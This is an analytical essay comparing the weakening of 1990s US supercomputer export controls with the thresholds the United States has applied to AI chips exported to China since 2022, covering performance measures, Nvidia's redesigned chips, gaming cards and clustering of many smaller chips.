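# Whether AI chip export controls avoid the problems that weakened 1990s supercomputer controls

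## How the 1990s supercomputer controls worked and why they weakened

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has applied them to computers for most of the history of computing. In the 1980s and 1990s it tried to keep supercomputers from the Soviet bloc, China and a changing list of other countries, because weapons designers and codebreakers used them. Those controls weakened considerably as ordinary microprocessors became fast, cheap and easy to combine. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. Whether the newer controls weaken too depends on how many of the same causes apply to AI chips, which come from a few factories and depend on a few makers of memory and manufacturing equipment.

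An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. Developers use accelerators both to train models and to run them. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, using an enormous quantity of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. In both cases the chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. Training a leading model takes a cluster of many thousands of accelerators working on one task. The links that carry data between the cluster's chips and machines are called the interconnect, and when it is slow, the chips sit idle waiting for data from one another. The supercomputers of the 1990s also had processors,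 memory and links, and part of the argument over controls was about which of these to count.

### A moving threshold

Through the mid-1980s, the United States controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the personal computer ended that policy. Firms around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through too many channels to monitor. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT.

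Japanese firms had started to build supercomputers, so the United States could no longer withhold them alone, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate exports jointly. For seven years they used a list of the ten or so fastest machines, and the Commerce Department added any new model that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a movable decimal point) per second. Nobody published the terms, and manufacturers complained that decisions were arbitrary. In 1988 Congress told the department to publish a definition of a supercomputer.

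In 1991 the two governments dropped the list and defined a supercomputer by a performance threshold of 195 Mtops. Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, are the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). The United States and its allies had adopted that measure the year before in CoCom, the committee through which they coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc. The CTP formula takes the rate at which each processing element executes instructions, adjusts it for word length (how many bits the element handles at once), and adds up the results, with some allowance for losses from combining the elements. A licensing officer could calculate CTP from the hardware specification alone. This was deliberate, because a test that ran code would also have measured the quality of the software.

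Exporting a machine at or above the threshold required a license and usually safeguards at the buyer's site. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops. Japan would agree only to 1,500, which became the threshold in February 1994.

Two years later, the government replaced the single threshold with rules that varied by destination. The terms are in *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. From January 1996, buyers in 28 friendly countries (tier 1) needed no license. Buyers in 106 others (tier 2) needed one only for machines above 10,000 Mtops. The fifty countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, had two thresholds: 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and those suspected of weapons proliferation, and 7,000 for everyone else. Seven countries in tier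 4, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a near-embargo. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military. Approved licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Over the same period, exports of high-performance machines rose from 301 to 3,330, even though the later count excludes machines below 2,000 Mtops.

In 1997 it emerged that some of those American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and Chinese sites with possible military links. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over 17 machines sent to the Russian laboratory. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, a history of the policy since the end of the Cold War, Johnston (1998) attributes the decade's one real tightening of the controls to these revelations. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify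 Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and gave the government ten days to object.

The threshold kept rising despite the tightening. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace it into the next decade. In the table below, the rows up to 1994 give the joint American and Japanese definition of a supercomputer, and the later rows give the level above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a license.

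| Date of decision | Level in Mtops | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Replaces the list of named machines |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Separate military line ends during 2000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merge |
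| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March 2002 |

The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 Mtops in under eleven years, a nearly thousandfold increase that amounts to doubling about every thirteen months. The threshold for China did not change for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half. The last increase was reportedly a response to a single product, Intel's Itanium processor. One Itanium rated about 6,500 Mtops, and a popular server with 32 of them rated about 190,000. In January 2003 the Bush administration also removed the license requirement for most sales of general-purpose microprocessors, but kept it for military users in countries such as China and Russia and for states it listed as supporters of terrorism.

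### Three premises and six qualities

Goodman and colleagues had about three months in 1995 to work out where the threshold should sit. They began by asking what would have to be true for any threshold to make sense, and arrived at three premises:

1. There are problems of great importance to national security that nobody can solve without high-performance computing, or that people can solve only badly without it.
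2. There are countries of concern with the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
3. The machines have features that make effective control possible.

There is no reason to have a control without both the need and a capable rival, and no way to run one unless the machines are controllable. According to the paper, all three premises held during the Cold War, when there were few known cases of a rival covertly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer.

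To test whether the need was real, they asked military engineers for the smallest machine that would still do their job. The answer often depends on how soon the result is needed. A computer that takes a week to break a code is no use if the message matters only for a day. For a problem of fixed size, the minimum falls over the years as algorithms improve, and it never rises. They drew each application as a stalactite hanging from the top of a chart, with its tip at the minimum computing power it needs, and showed the performance of freely obtainable computers as a line rising from below. Once the line passes a tip, export controls can't keep that application from a rival by withholding hardware. The line had already passed many of the tips. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the often-told example of the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops.

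The paper defined controllability as the degree to which governments and sellers can track and restrict a machine's sale, location and use at a tolerable cost. How much cost is tolerable depends on how much one fears the export. The paper named six qualities that determine controllability.

Size is the most obvious factor in how easily a computer can be controlled. A big machine needs liquid cooling, a special power supply and its own room, while a small one can go anywhere. Age matters because owners replace machines and resell them. One vendor of high-end systems reported that customers removed half of them within four years, after which the maker may not know where a machine is or how it is being used. Scalability is how easily a buyer can add power after the purchase. In March 1994, Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, was selling its PowerChallenge for $128,000 with two processors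 and $1.2 million with the maximum of eighteen. Customers could usually add boards to machines of this kind without a visit from the company, so a small, legal machine could become a large one without anyone in the United States knowing.

The other three qualities concern the market: the number of units, the use of dealers, and the price of the entry-level model. A dozen units are easy to track and tens of thousands are impossible, with companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranging from about 200 units to several thousand. Dealer networks make tracking harder because no single firm sees a machine all the way from factory to installation. The entry-level price determines the size of the market, and many universities and corporate departments could afford a computer that cost less than roughly half a million dollars.

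### The lower bound of controllability

A traditional supercomputer did well on all six counts. It cost more than $10 million, the maker sold it directly and helped to run it, and only tens of them existed. The trouble began when all the workstation makers brought out symmetric multiprocessors between 1992 and 1995. These were cabinets in which several ordinary processors shared one memory and one operating system. The performance of this class grew a hundredfold in three years. The machines were compact, were sold through dealers, and ran for years with little or no help from the vendor.

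The most powerful of them, the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400, set what the authors called the lower bound of controllability, which is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot in practice keep from a determined buyer. The authors put this bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, when the official threshold was 1,500. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

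A new model did not count toward the bound immediately, because dealers needed time to distribute it and a second-hand market needed time to form. The authors estimated that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, near the end of its product cycle. The machines that would set the bound in 1997 were therefore already coming onto the market in 1995, so the near-term forecast took little guesswork. The two-year figure was a judgment, and the authors admitted that it might be too long, since workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales within two years. For some models, one year might be closer.

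Rivals could also build their own machines, so the bound had to account for whatever they already had. India's weather bureau, for example, received a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept the country's scientists away from it. The restrictions and the price led Indian engineers to build the Param series from processors that anyone could buy, and in 1992 a 64-processor Param reached 1.5 billion operations per second. China and Russia had similar projects. By 1995, though, Western multiprocessors had overtaken most if not all of these projects, and the easiest way for a foreign laboratory to get a powerful computer was to buy an American one.

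The controls also depended on there being applications worth protecting that needed computers above the lower bound. Most of the roughly 600 American research and weapons-development applications in the study needed less than 1,000 Mtops. The study concluded that export controls could do nothing about a first-generation nuclear weapon, and that codebreaking no longer justified the controls because much of it ran well on common equipment. The applications still above the bound were mostly the processing of sensor data in the field and at sea (submarine detection, radar imaging, defense against cruise missiles) and military weather forecasting. They clustered around 7,000 and 10,000 Mtops. At least 250 installations worldwide exceeded the lower bound in June 1995. The study therefore concluded that all three premises still held, but only barely, and that a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000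 Mtops would be adequate until 1997 if the government reviewed it every year.

They were more pessimistic about the long run. They left workstation clusters largely out of the calculation, because clusters did well only on some kinds of problem. They also warned that CTP ignores memory, interconnect speed and much else that determines whether a machine can do a given job. They wrote that the premise of controllable machines would finally fail if the industry stopped building powerful individual systems from proprietary parts and turned to "basically uncontrollable building blocks" that users could combine. That is the development to look for in AI chips, though it is less obvious there than it was with workstations, because the individual accelerator is itself the controlled item, whereas the workstation processor was a mass-market product that came to be used in supercomputers.

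### The evidence behind the word "uncontrollable"

The executive branch relied on figures from a Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, when it drew up the 1996 tiers, and GAO later examined the evidence for them. In Stanford's abstract, *Building on the Basics* treats it as established that "the export of certain computer systems cannot be effectively controlled". GAO did not think the study had established this. The study argued that controlling machines below its performance bound would cost too much, but it did not estimate the cost. Its criteria were also vague. For example, the limit on how many units could be tracked might be 200 or several thousand. GAO accepted the study's account of the pace of computer technology but not its inference that computers cannot be controlled if they are fast and widely sold.

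GAO's other objection concerned the premise about capable rivals. The government had asked the Stanford team to assess what countries of concern could do with high-performance computers, but the team described only American uses. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not collect such data systematically, and the study had asked for better data. The lack of data is a fair excuse for the team, but not for the officials who relied on its work. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because, according to a former official there, it had no instructions to make one. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how other countries could use such machines in nuclear weapons work, but the Commerce Department did not use it.

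The Energy Department produced a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules had changed. It found that more powerful computers would potentially have the greatest effect on China's nuclear program, especially under a ban on test explosions, when simulation must replace testing. India and Pakistan, which had just carried out nuclear tests, could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops. A country building its first crude weapon needed only personal computers. The nuclear case for controls was thus narrower than it had been in the Cold War, but stronger than the 1995 study suggested. That study had concluded that the nuclear applications likely to interest a rival lay below the line.

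GAO's companion report, *Export Controls* (1998), concluded that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources without restriction. American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, and one German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries, but Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones. American exporters could not name any sale in a tier 3 country that they had lost to a foreign competitor. China, India and Russia built machines in small numbers, most of which were believed to perform at around 2,000 to 2,500 Mtops.

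In May 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox that had investigated technology transfers to China released a report repeating GAO's criticism of the Stanford study. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the committee found that Chinese users had got around the controls, American officials had not enforced them properly, and buyers in China were combining lower-end machines to get more power. The committee wanted the intelligence agencies to assess the threat from computer exports to China every year, since nobody had done so in 1995.

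Commerce responded that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War" and that foreign availability was the wrong test in a global market with a huge installed base of machines. It added that computing power was secondary for many military applications and that computers were not a choke point for weapons production. The Defense Department replied that it had considered the risks and that the Stanford study was one of many inputs. When GAO asked for the supporting material, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study, and Defense sent no new documents. GAO also pointed out that the Defense Department, in its own list of critical technologies, had described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare and to weapons of mass destruction.

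GAO had better evidence, but the two sides were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether a buyer in China could get a comparable machine without restrictions from a non-American seller, and concluded that it mostly could not. Goodman and colleagues asked whether anyone could keep track of American machines once dealers had sold thousands of them, and concluded that no one could. They can both be right, because a country can have a near-monopoly on a product and still lose track of where it ends up. The same distinction applies to AI chips, whose supply is also concentrated.

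### Did policy give way before technology?

Johnston thinks the controls were relaxed more for political than for technical reasons. In his account, people who wanted to promote trade drove the debate after the Cold War. The computer industry lobbied hard, there was no urgent enemy to justify strict controls, and the administration largely ignored the specialists who warned about weapons proliferation. He also acknowledges the technical pressure. He says control became difficult in the late 1980s, when other ways to reach supercomputer performance appeared, and notes that by 1993 the 195 Mtops threshold covered ordinary workstations.

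Comparing the thresholds with the Stanford estimates gives a rough test of his view. In 1995 the lower bound was about 4,200 Mtops and the threshold was 1,500, so policy was well behind technology. In 1996 the bound was about 4,800, and the new threshold for civilian buyers in China and Russia was 7,000. This put policy about a year ahead, since the bound was expected to reach 7,600 in 1997. By the end of the decade policy was behind again, with the bound estimated at more than 16,000 and the civilian threshold at only 12,300. For military buyers, policy never ran ahead in these years. Their limit of 2,000 Mtops was far below the level the study had called uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. On these figures, the criticism that controls were loosened too early holds only for civilian buyers in China and Russia, and for about a year. It may also hold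 for the 1994 change, for which nobody had calculated a bound.

The comparison is only as good as the Stanford numbers, and there is reason to think that machines were "uncontrollable" partly because of the rules at the time. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a later study for the same two departments, discussed a procedure that would rate each computer at the highest performance its owner could upgrade it to, instead of its performance when shipped. That would remove the worry about secret upgrades. GAO took the idea as proof that better rules could make such machines controllable again. This overstates the effect, because rating a machine differently does nothing about resale, dealers or the large number of machines. It does show that scalability, one of the six qualities, was a problem partly because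 of how the rules rated computers.

The government was more comfortable with the forecasts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration ran the controls and became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002. When it announced the 1998 study, it said the 1995 predictions had proved correct, citing the prediction that computers above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. That was a much easier test than the 1995 estimate that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already impossible to control.

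### Did technology defeat the controls?

China bought most of its American high-performance computers within the rules. Between January 1996 and September 1997 it imported 77, all without an individual license. Little evidence emerged that rivals got machines in spite of the rules. GAO asked the agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine past the limit, and they had none to offer, though few people were in a position to find any because China refused inspections until 1998. In two of the best-known diversions, the US government got the computers moved. A Sun Microsystems machine came back from a Chinese military research institute in 1997, and Russia eventually transferred 16 IBM computers from its weapons laboratory at Sarov to a commercial center.

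The scope of the controls shrank. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found them "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Many applications were of military interest, but it had become hard to find one that strongly satisfied all three premises behind the controls: that the application was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue it, and that the country would be severely held back without a computer that could still be controlled. As common machines improved, fewer tasks needed an uncommon one, and the most demanding tasks were often beyond those countries for other reasons.

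By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. Many computers that would have needed a license for any buyer in China in 1996 were by then on sale in ordinary shops. License applications for exports of computer equipment, technology and software to China reportedly totaled $35 million in fiscal 2004, when the United States was selling China $780 million worth of computers and components a year. Yet the controls remained law. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending them, but he kept them because a 1997 law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's provisions. The controls still worked for the few machines above the licensing threshold, but the threshold had been raised above nearly everything people wanted to buy.

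The controls outlasted the usefulness of their performance measure, Mtops. In December 2000 GAO, which had earlier faulted the administration for relaxing controls too readily, called for an end to the use of Mtops. Within a few months, the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, did the same. The institute argued that no other parameter would work better, because high-performance computers were no longer primarily stand-alone products. Governments kept looking for one, and in December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that had succeeded CoCom, approved adjusted peak performance, which rates a computer by how fast it adds and multiplies long floating-point numbers.

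## Performance thresholds and how quickly they go out of date

Adjusted peak performance, which replaced CTP, counts calculations on 64-bit numbers, the kind that weather models and weapons simulations need. AI models can use much shorter numbers, so chipmakers have given more of each accelerator to 16-bit, 8-bit and lately 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compiled the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025 and found that 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. A control based on adjusted peak performance would rate Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, below the H100, although the B300 is much faster at AI work.

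A performance threshold therefore requires choosing a measure and then a number, and either can go out of date. If the fastest chips improve well beyond a fixed number, the control becomes stricter, because restricted buyers fall further behind everyone else. If ordinary products reach the number, as happened in the 1990s, the government has to either license products sold in shops or raise the number. The measure goes out of date when designers learn to build chips that score low on it but still do the job well, which happened within months with AI chips.

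### The 2022 test and Nvidia's answer to it

In October 2022 BIS began to require a license for exports to China of any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on a scale BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and had links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined.

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

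TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same score. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. The formula uses the theoretical peak for dense data, so it ignores the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for data in which half the numbers are zeros.

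The interconnect condition made sense because a chip with slow links is less useful for training large models. But the rule was weak because a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions. Nvidia's A100, its leading accelerator from 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule only just covered it. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with links cut to the same speed.

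*Nvidia swerves Chinese sanctions*, a magazine article on Pocketmags, put the redesigned chips at about 70 percent of the originals' performance. This figure can only be rough, because the loss depends on how much data the chips need to exchange. The H800 matched the H100 in AI arithmetic, with more than three times the threshold TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower links by changing how it divided the work among the chips.

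### Performance density

The workaround lasted a year, until BIS dropped the interconnect condition in October 2023. The agency had learned that some chips the rule didn't cover were nearly as good for training AI models as those it did (BIS 2023). The A800 and H800 then required a license because of their speed alone.

That change would have left another way around the rule. A buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring under 4,800, and combine them into something just as powerful. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. Only the area that uses modern, non-planar transistors counts, so a designer can't lower the score by attaching a slab of older silicon. For data-center chips, the two measures together give these rules:

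| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |

Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the 4,800 threshold. But each also has a quarter of the area, so the density is still 19.4, more than three times the limit. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, where the density test no longer applies, and the buyer would then have ten times as many chips to mount, power and connect. The designer could instead spread the same speed over more silicon, but that is expensive because the silicon has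 to come from an advanced factory.

Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas (826 square millimeters for the A100 and 814 for the H100) give the following results:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No license | License |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | No license | License |
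| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | No license | No license |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. The chip is the same size as an H100, but most of its arithmetic capacity is disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, just 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is a little below 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimeters to fall outside the rule, and the largest chip that factories can print in one piece is about 860. The H20 is almost exactly the fastest one-piece chip that the rule did not restrict. Because BIS had dropped the interconnect condition, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full-speed links of 900 gigabytes per second.

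### What a chip's rating leaves out

CTP measured a whole computer as shipped, so it missed later upgrades and networks of separate machines. TPP measures a single chip, which removes the problem of secret upgrades because nobody can add processors to an accelerator after buying it. But a chip's TPP is the same whether it works alone or alongside 100,000 others, so a buyer can assemble an installation of any size from chips that each fall below the threshold. The performance density limit guards against designers dividing a fast chip into smaller ones, but it doesn't stop a buyer from accumulating large numbers of H20s.

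TPP doesn't count memory, and neither did CTP, but the omission matters more for AI chips because so much of their work is inference. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer piece by piece (decoding), and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every piece. Decoding speed therefore usually depends on memory bandwidth, which is higher on the H20 (about 4.0 terabytes per second) than on the H100 (3.35). The H20 also has more memory, with 96 gigabytes compared with the H100's usual 80.

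Estimates of the H20's performance therefore vary widely. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that it is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory. That is close to the ratio of the two chips' TPPs. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware thresholds, puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's raw arithmetic speed, so the higher figure can't describe training in general, though it may be too low for decoding. The paper's better evidence is that the Chinese company Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a strong open-weight model, on H20s. The paper argues that more efficient training software can get around any limit on processing performance.

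Designers can do better still within the rules by aiming for inference. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, systematically searched compliant designs and found that the best were only 4 percent faster than a restricted baseline chip at prefill but 27 percent faster at decoding. They also found that rules combining theoretical speed with limits on a chip's internal architecture predict performance much better than speed alone. For a given limit, the spread in performance was up to 42 times narrower.

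### Later thresholds

BIS revised the 2023 rules in spring 2024 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory that December. The new controls set a limit of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the memory package. They apply to memory sold separately, for instance to a Chinese chipmaker, but exempt memory already mounted beside a processor, so the H20 was unaffected. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 without changing the published thresholds. It told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, now needed a license. Within months the government agreed to grant licenses.

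In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to its published thresholds for finished chips. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's figures, so BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products. The 4,800 threshold did not change, and chips above it still need a license.

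BIS seems to have learned from the A800 and the H20. To qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and its shipments to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers. A chip made only for China would fail both conditions. An independent American laboratory must also test samples to confirm their speed, memory and interconnect, whereas in the 1990s a licensing officer calculated the rating from a specification.

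The most recent change deals with whole installations. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* introduced a license requirement for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies above a combined TPP of 12 million. About 760 H100s or 215 B300s would reach that total.

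BIS's 2022 rules already covered whole systems through a separate control on supplies for supercomputers, which BIS defined by their speed and the space they occupy. The new rule goes further by adding up the computing in data centers that operate as a unit over a network. Such a limit can miss a large job that customers split among many small rentals, a possibility Tang and Tran warned of before the rule came out. If a job can run on ten clusters, the threshold for each may have to be a tenth as high, and it would then cover many more harmless users.

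### Gaming cards

Gaming cards are the AI-capable product most likely to repeat the history of the workstation. They sell in huge numbers, their processors are closely related to those in data centers, and every generation is faster. BIS anticipated the problem in its 2023 rule, which does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if the maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. The stated aim was to keep the rule from covering more ordinary chips as they improved. A gaming chip at or above 4,800 can go to a civilian buyer in China after notice to BIS and a 25-day review. TweakTown's *US government restricts NVIDIA H800, A800 AI GPUs to China* reported that game consoles and smartphones stayed outside the controls.

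Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, had been on sale since October 2022 and was already over the limit, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then produced the RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. It did the same with the next generation in January 2025. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and its Chinese version, the 5090D, has a TPP of about 4,750.

This resembles the early 1990s, when the definition of a supercomputer came to cover ordinary workstations. In both cases officials set a threshold with expensive machines in mind, and a mass-market product soon passed it. The governments of the 1990s used one threshold for every kind of computer, so they could decontrol workstations only by decontrolling everything else of the same speed. BIS, by contrast, has been able to allow gaming cards with twice the TPP of an H20 while keeping its limits on data-center chips. Nvidia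 has also so far adapted its products to the limit. The TPP of its best gaming card for China rose by about 1 percent between the 4090D and the 5090D, while the 1990s threshold rose more than sevenfold at its first revision.

The exemption depends on a chip's intended use, which is partly a matter of marketing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* advised BIS to keep the distinction for now because chip designers can easily game more precise technical definitions. The institute thought that Chinese organizations probably had partial access to gaming cards through legal channels and some through illegal ones. Ning and Wentzlaff are more hopeful about a technical definition, arguing that a rule could specify architectural features that suit games and inherently limit a chip's AI performance. The H20 is a reason for caution, since Nvidia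 built it to fit a definition that BIS had just tightened.

It is less clear that gaming cards give China much computing power that the controls would otherwise deny it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that the best gaming cards are not much weaker than data-center chips for AI and may be better value. But large companies don't build their data centers from them, for legal and practical reasons. The RTX 4090, for example, has only 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that connect accelerators. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that there are enough gaming cards for a very large stockpile, and they expect intelligence agencies to notice anyone trying to build one. Buyers also can't upgrade a gaming card by adding boards, as many workstation owners could. The legal problem of the early 1990s has therefore returned,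 but with much less practical effect.

### Can revision keep up?

Aarne and Petrie accept that every technical threshold is imperfect, but argue that thresholds can work if someone keeps revising them. Their main evidence is the October 2023 rule. They think it covered the relevant chips, because widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds afterward. This is a reasonable test of a threshold, since nobody needs to smuggle a chip that is legal to buy. However, they should have given more weight to an exception, the H20, which Nvidia designed as a legal workaround after the revision and Tencent used to train a leading model.

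Revising the thresholds also takes time. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and the H20 needed no license for about eighteen months after the 2023 rule. Chips that reached China in the meantime are still there. Advance notice creates a similar problem. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too abruptly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It allowed thirty days before the 2023 rule took effect.

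Revisions can also either tighten or loosen the limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, with a TPP of 56,000, to the best Nvidia chip that China could have under each policy. With the H20 as the limit, the gap was 23.6-fold. Once the government agreed to allow the H200, the gap shrank to 3.54-fold, the same as if the 2022 rule had stayed in force and China could still buy the H800. These figures somewhat overstate the B300's lead, because it is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, its TPP is 36,000 and its lead over the H200 is about 2.3-fold. They also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips doubles about every 1.3 years. At that rate, a 23.6-fold gap equals about six years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap equals about two and a half.

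Pressure from machines on general sale was important in the 1990s, but it does not explain the threshold of 21,000 chosen in January 2026. The fastest gaming card scored about a third of that. Huawei's best accelerator, the Ascend 910C, was only slightly weaker than the H200, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025.

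## Building a large machine from uncontrolled parts

A limit on the speed of each computer or chip restrains a buyer only if it is hard to make many slow ones work together. Two hundred machines rated at 5,000 Mtops each have a combined rating of a million Mtops, but the owner can use less of it the more often the machines have to stop and exchange data.

Suppose one processor needs W seconds for a step of some job, and n processors share the work equally. Before the next step they must exchange D bytes over links that carry B bytes per second (the bandwidth), in k successive messages that each take L seconds to arrive however short they are (the latency). The step then takes roughly

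T = W/n + D/B + kL

Adding processors shrinks only the first term, so it hardly helps once the other two dominate. Loosely connected machines therefore run a job well only if it does a great deal of calculation for each byte exchanged.

### Workstation clusters in 1995

By the mid-1990s, laboratories and companies were linking their ordinary workstations, which mostly sat idle at night, and using free software to run large jobs across them. Goodman and colleagues had little doubt that such clusters were beyond government control. They wrote that a collection of computers is "only as controllable as its most controllable component", and most clusters had no controllable component.

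They left clusters out of the lower bound anyway, because the networks between workstations had bandwidth and latency 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters did very well on tasks that split into independent pieces, such as analyzing a batch of images or running one simulation many times with different inputs. They did badly on weather prediction and some large systems of equations, where each piece repeatedly depends on results from the others. In most of the cases an Intel researcher had collected, adding machines increased a cluster's speed up to a total of about 8 or 12 machines, and few clusters gained much beyond that.

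One test ran a weather model on a single-processor Cray Y-MP and on a cluster of 16 IBM workstations joined by 10-megabit Ethernet. The workstations were rated at about 40 Mtops each, or 640 Mtops combined, compared with 500 for the Cray. The cluster still took four times as long as the Cray, and adding workstations beyond the eighth did little to increase its speed. According to the researchers' performance models, the cluster would have reached only half the Cray's speed even with links 100 times faster. In a simulated test of air pollution over Los Angeles, 256 workstations beat a 16-processor Cray, but only when they were simulated with a fast network, a parallel file system and very efficient messaging software.

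A threshold high enough to reflect the best clusters would also have exempted integrated machines with the same rating from controls, and those machines were useful for many more tasks. Industry advisers to the Commerce Department had suggested assuming that workstations in a cluster run at 75 percent efficiency, which was far too optimistic for most work, according to the study.

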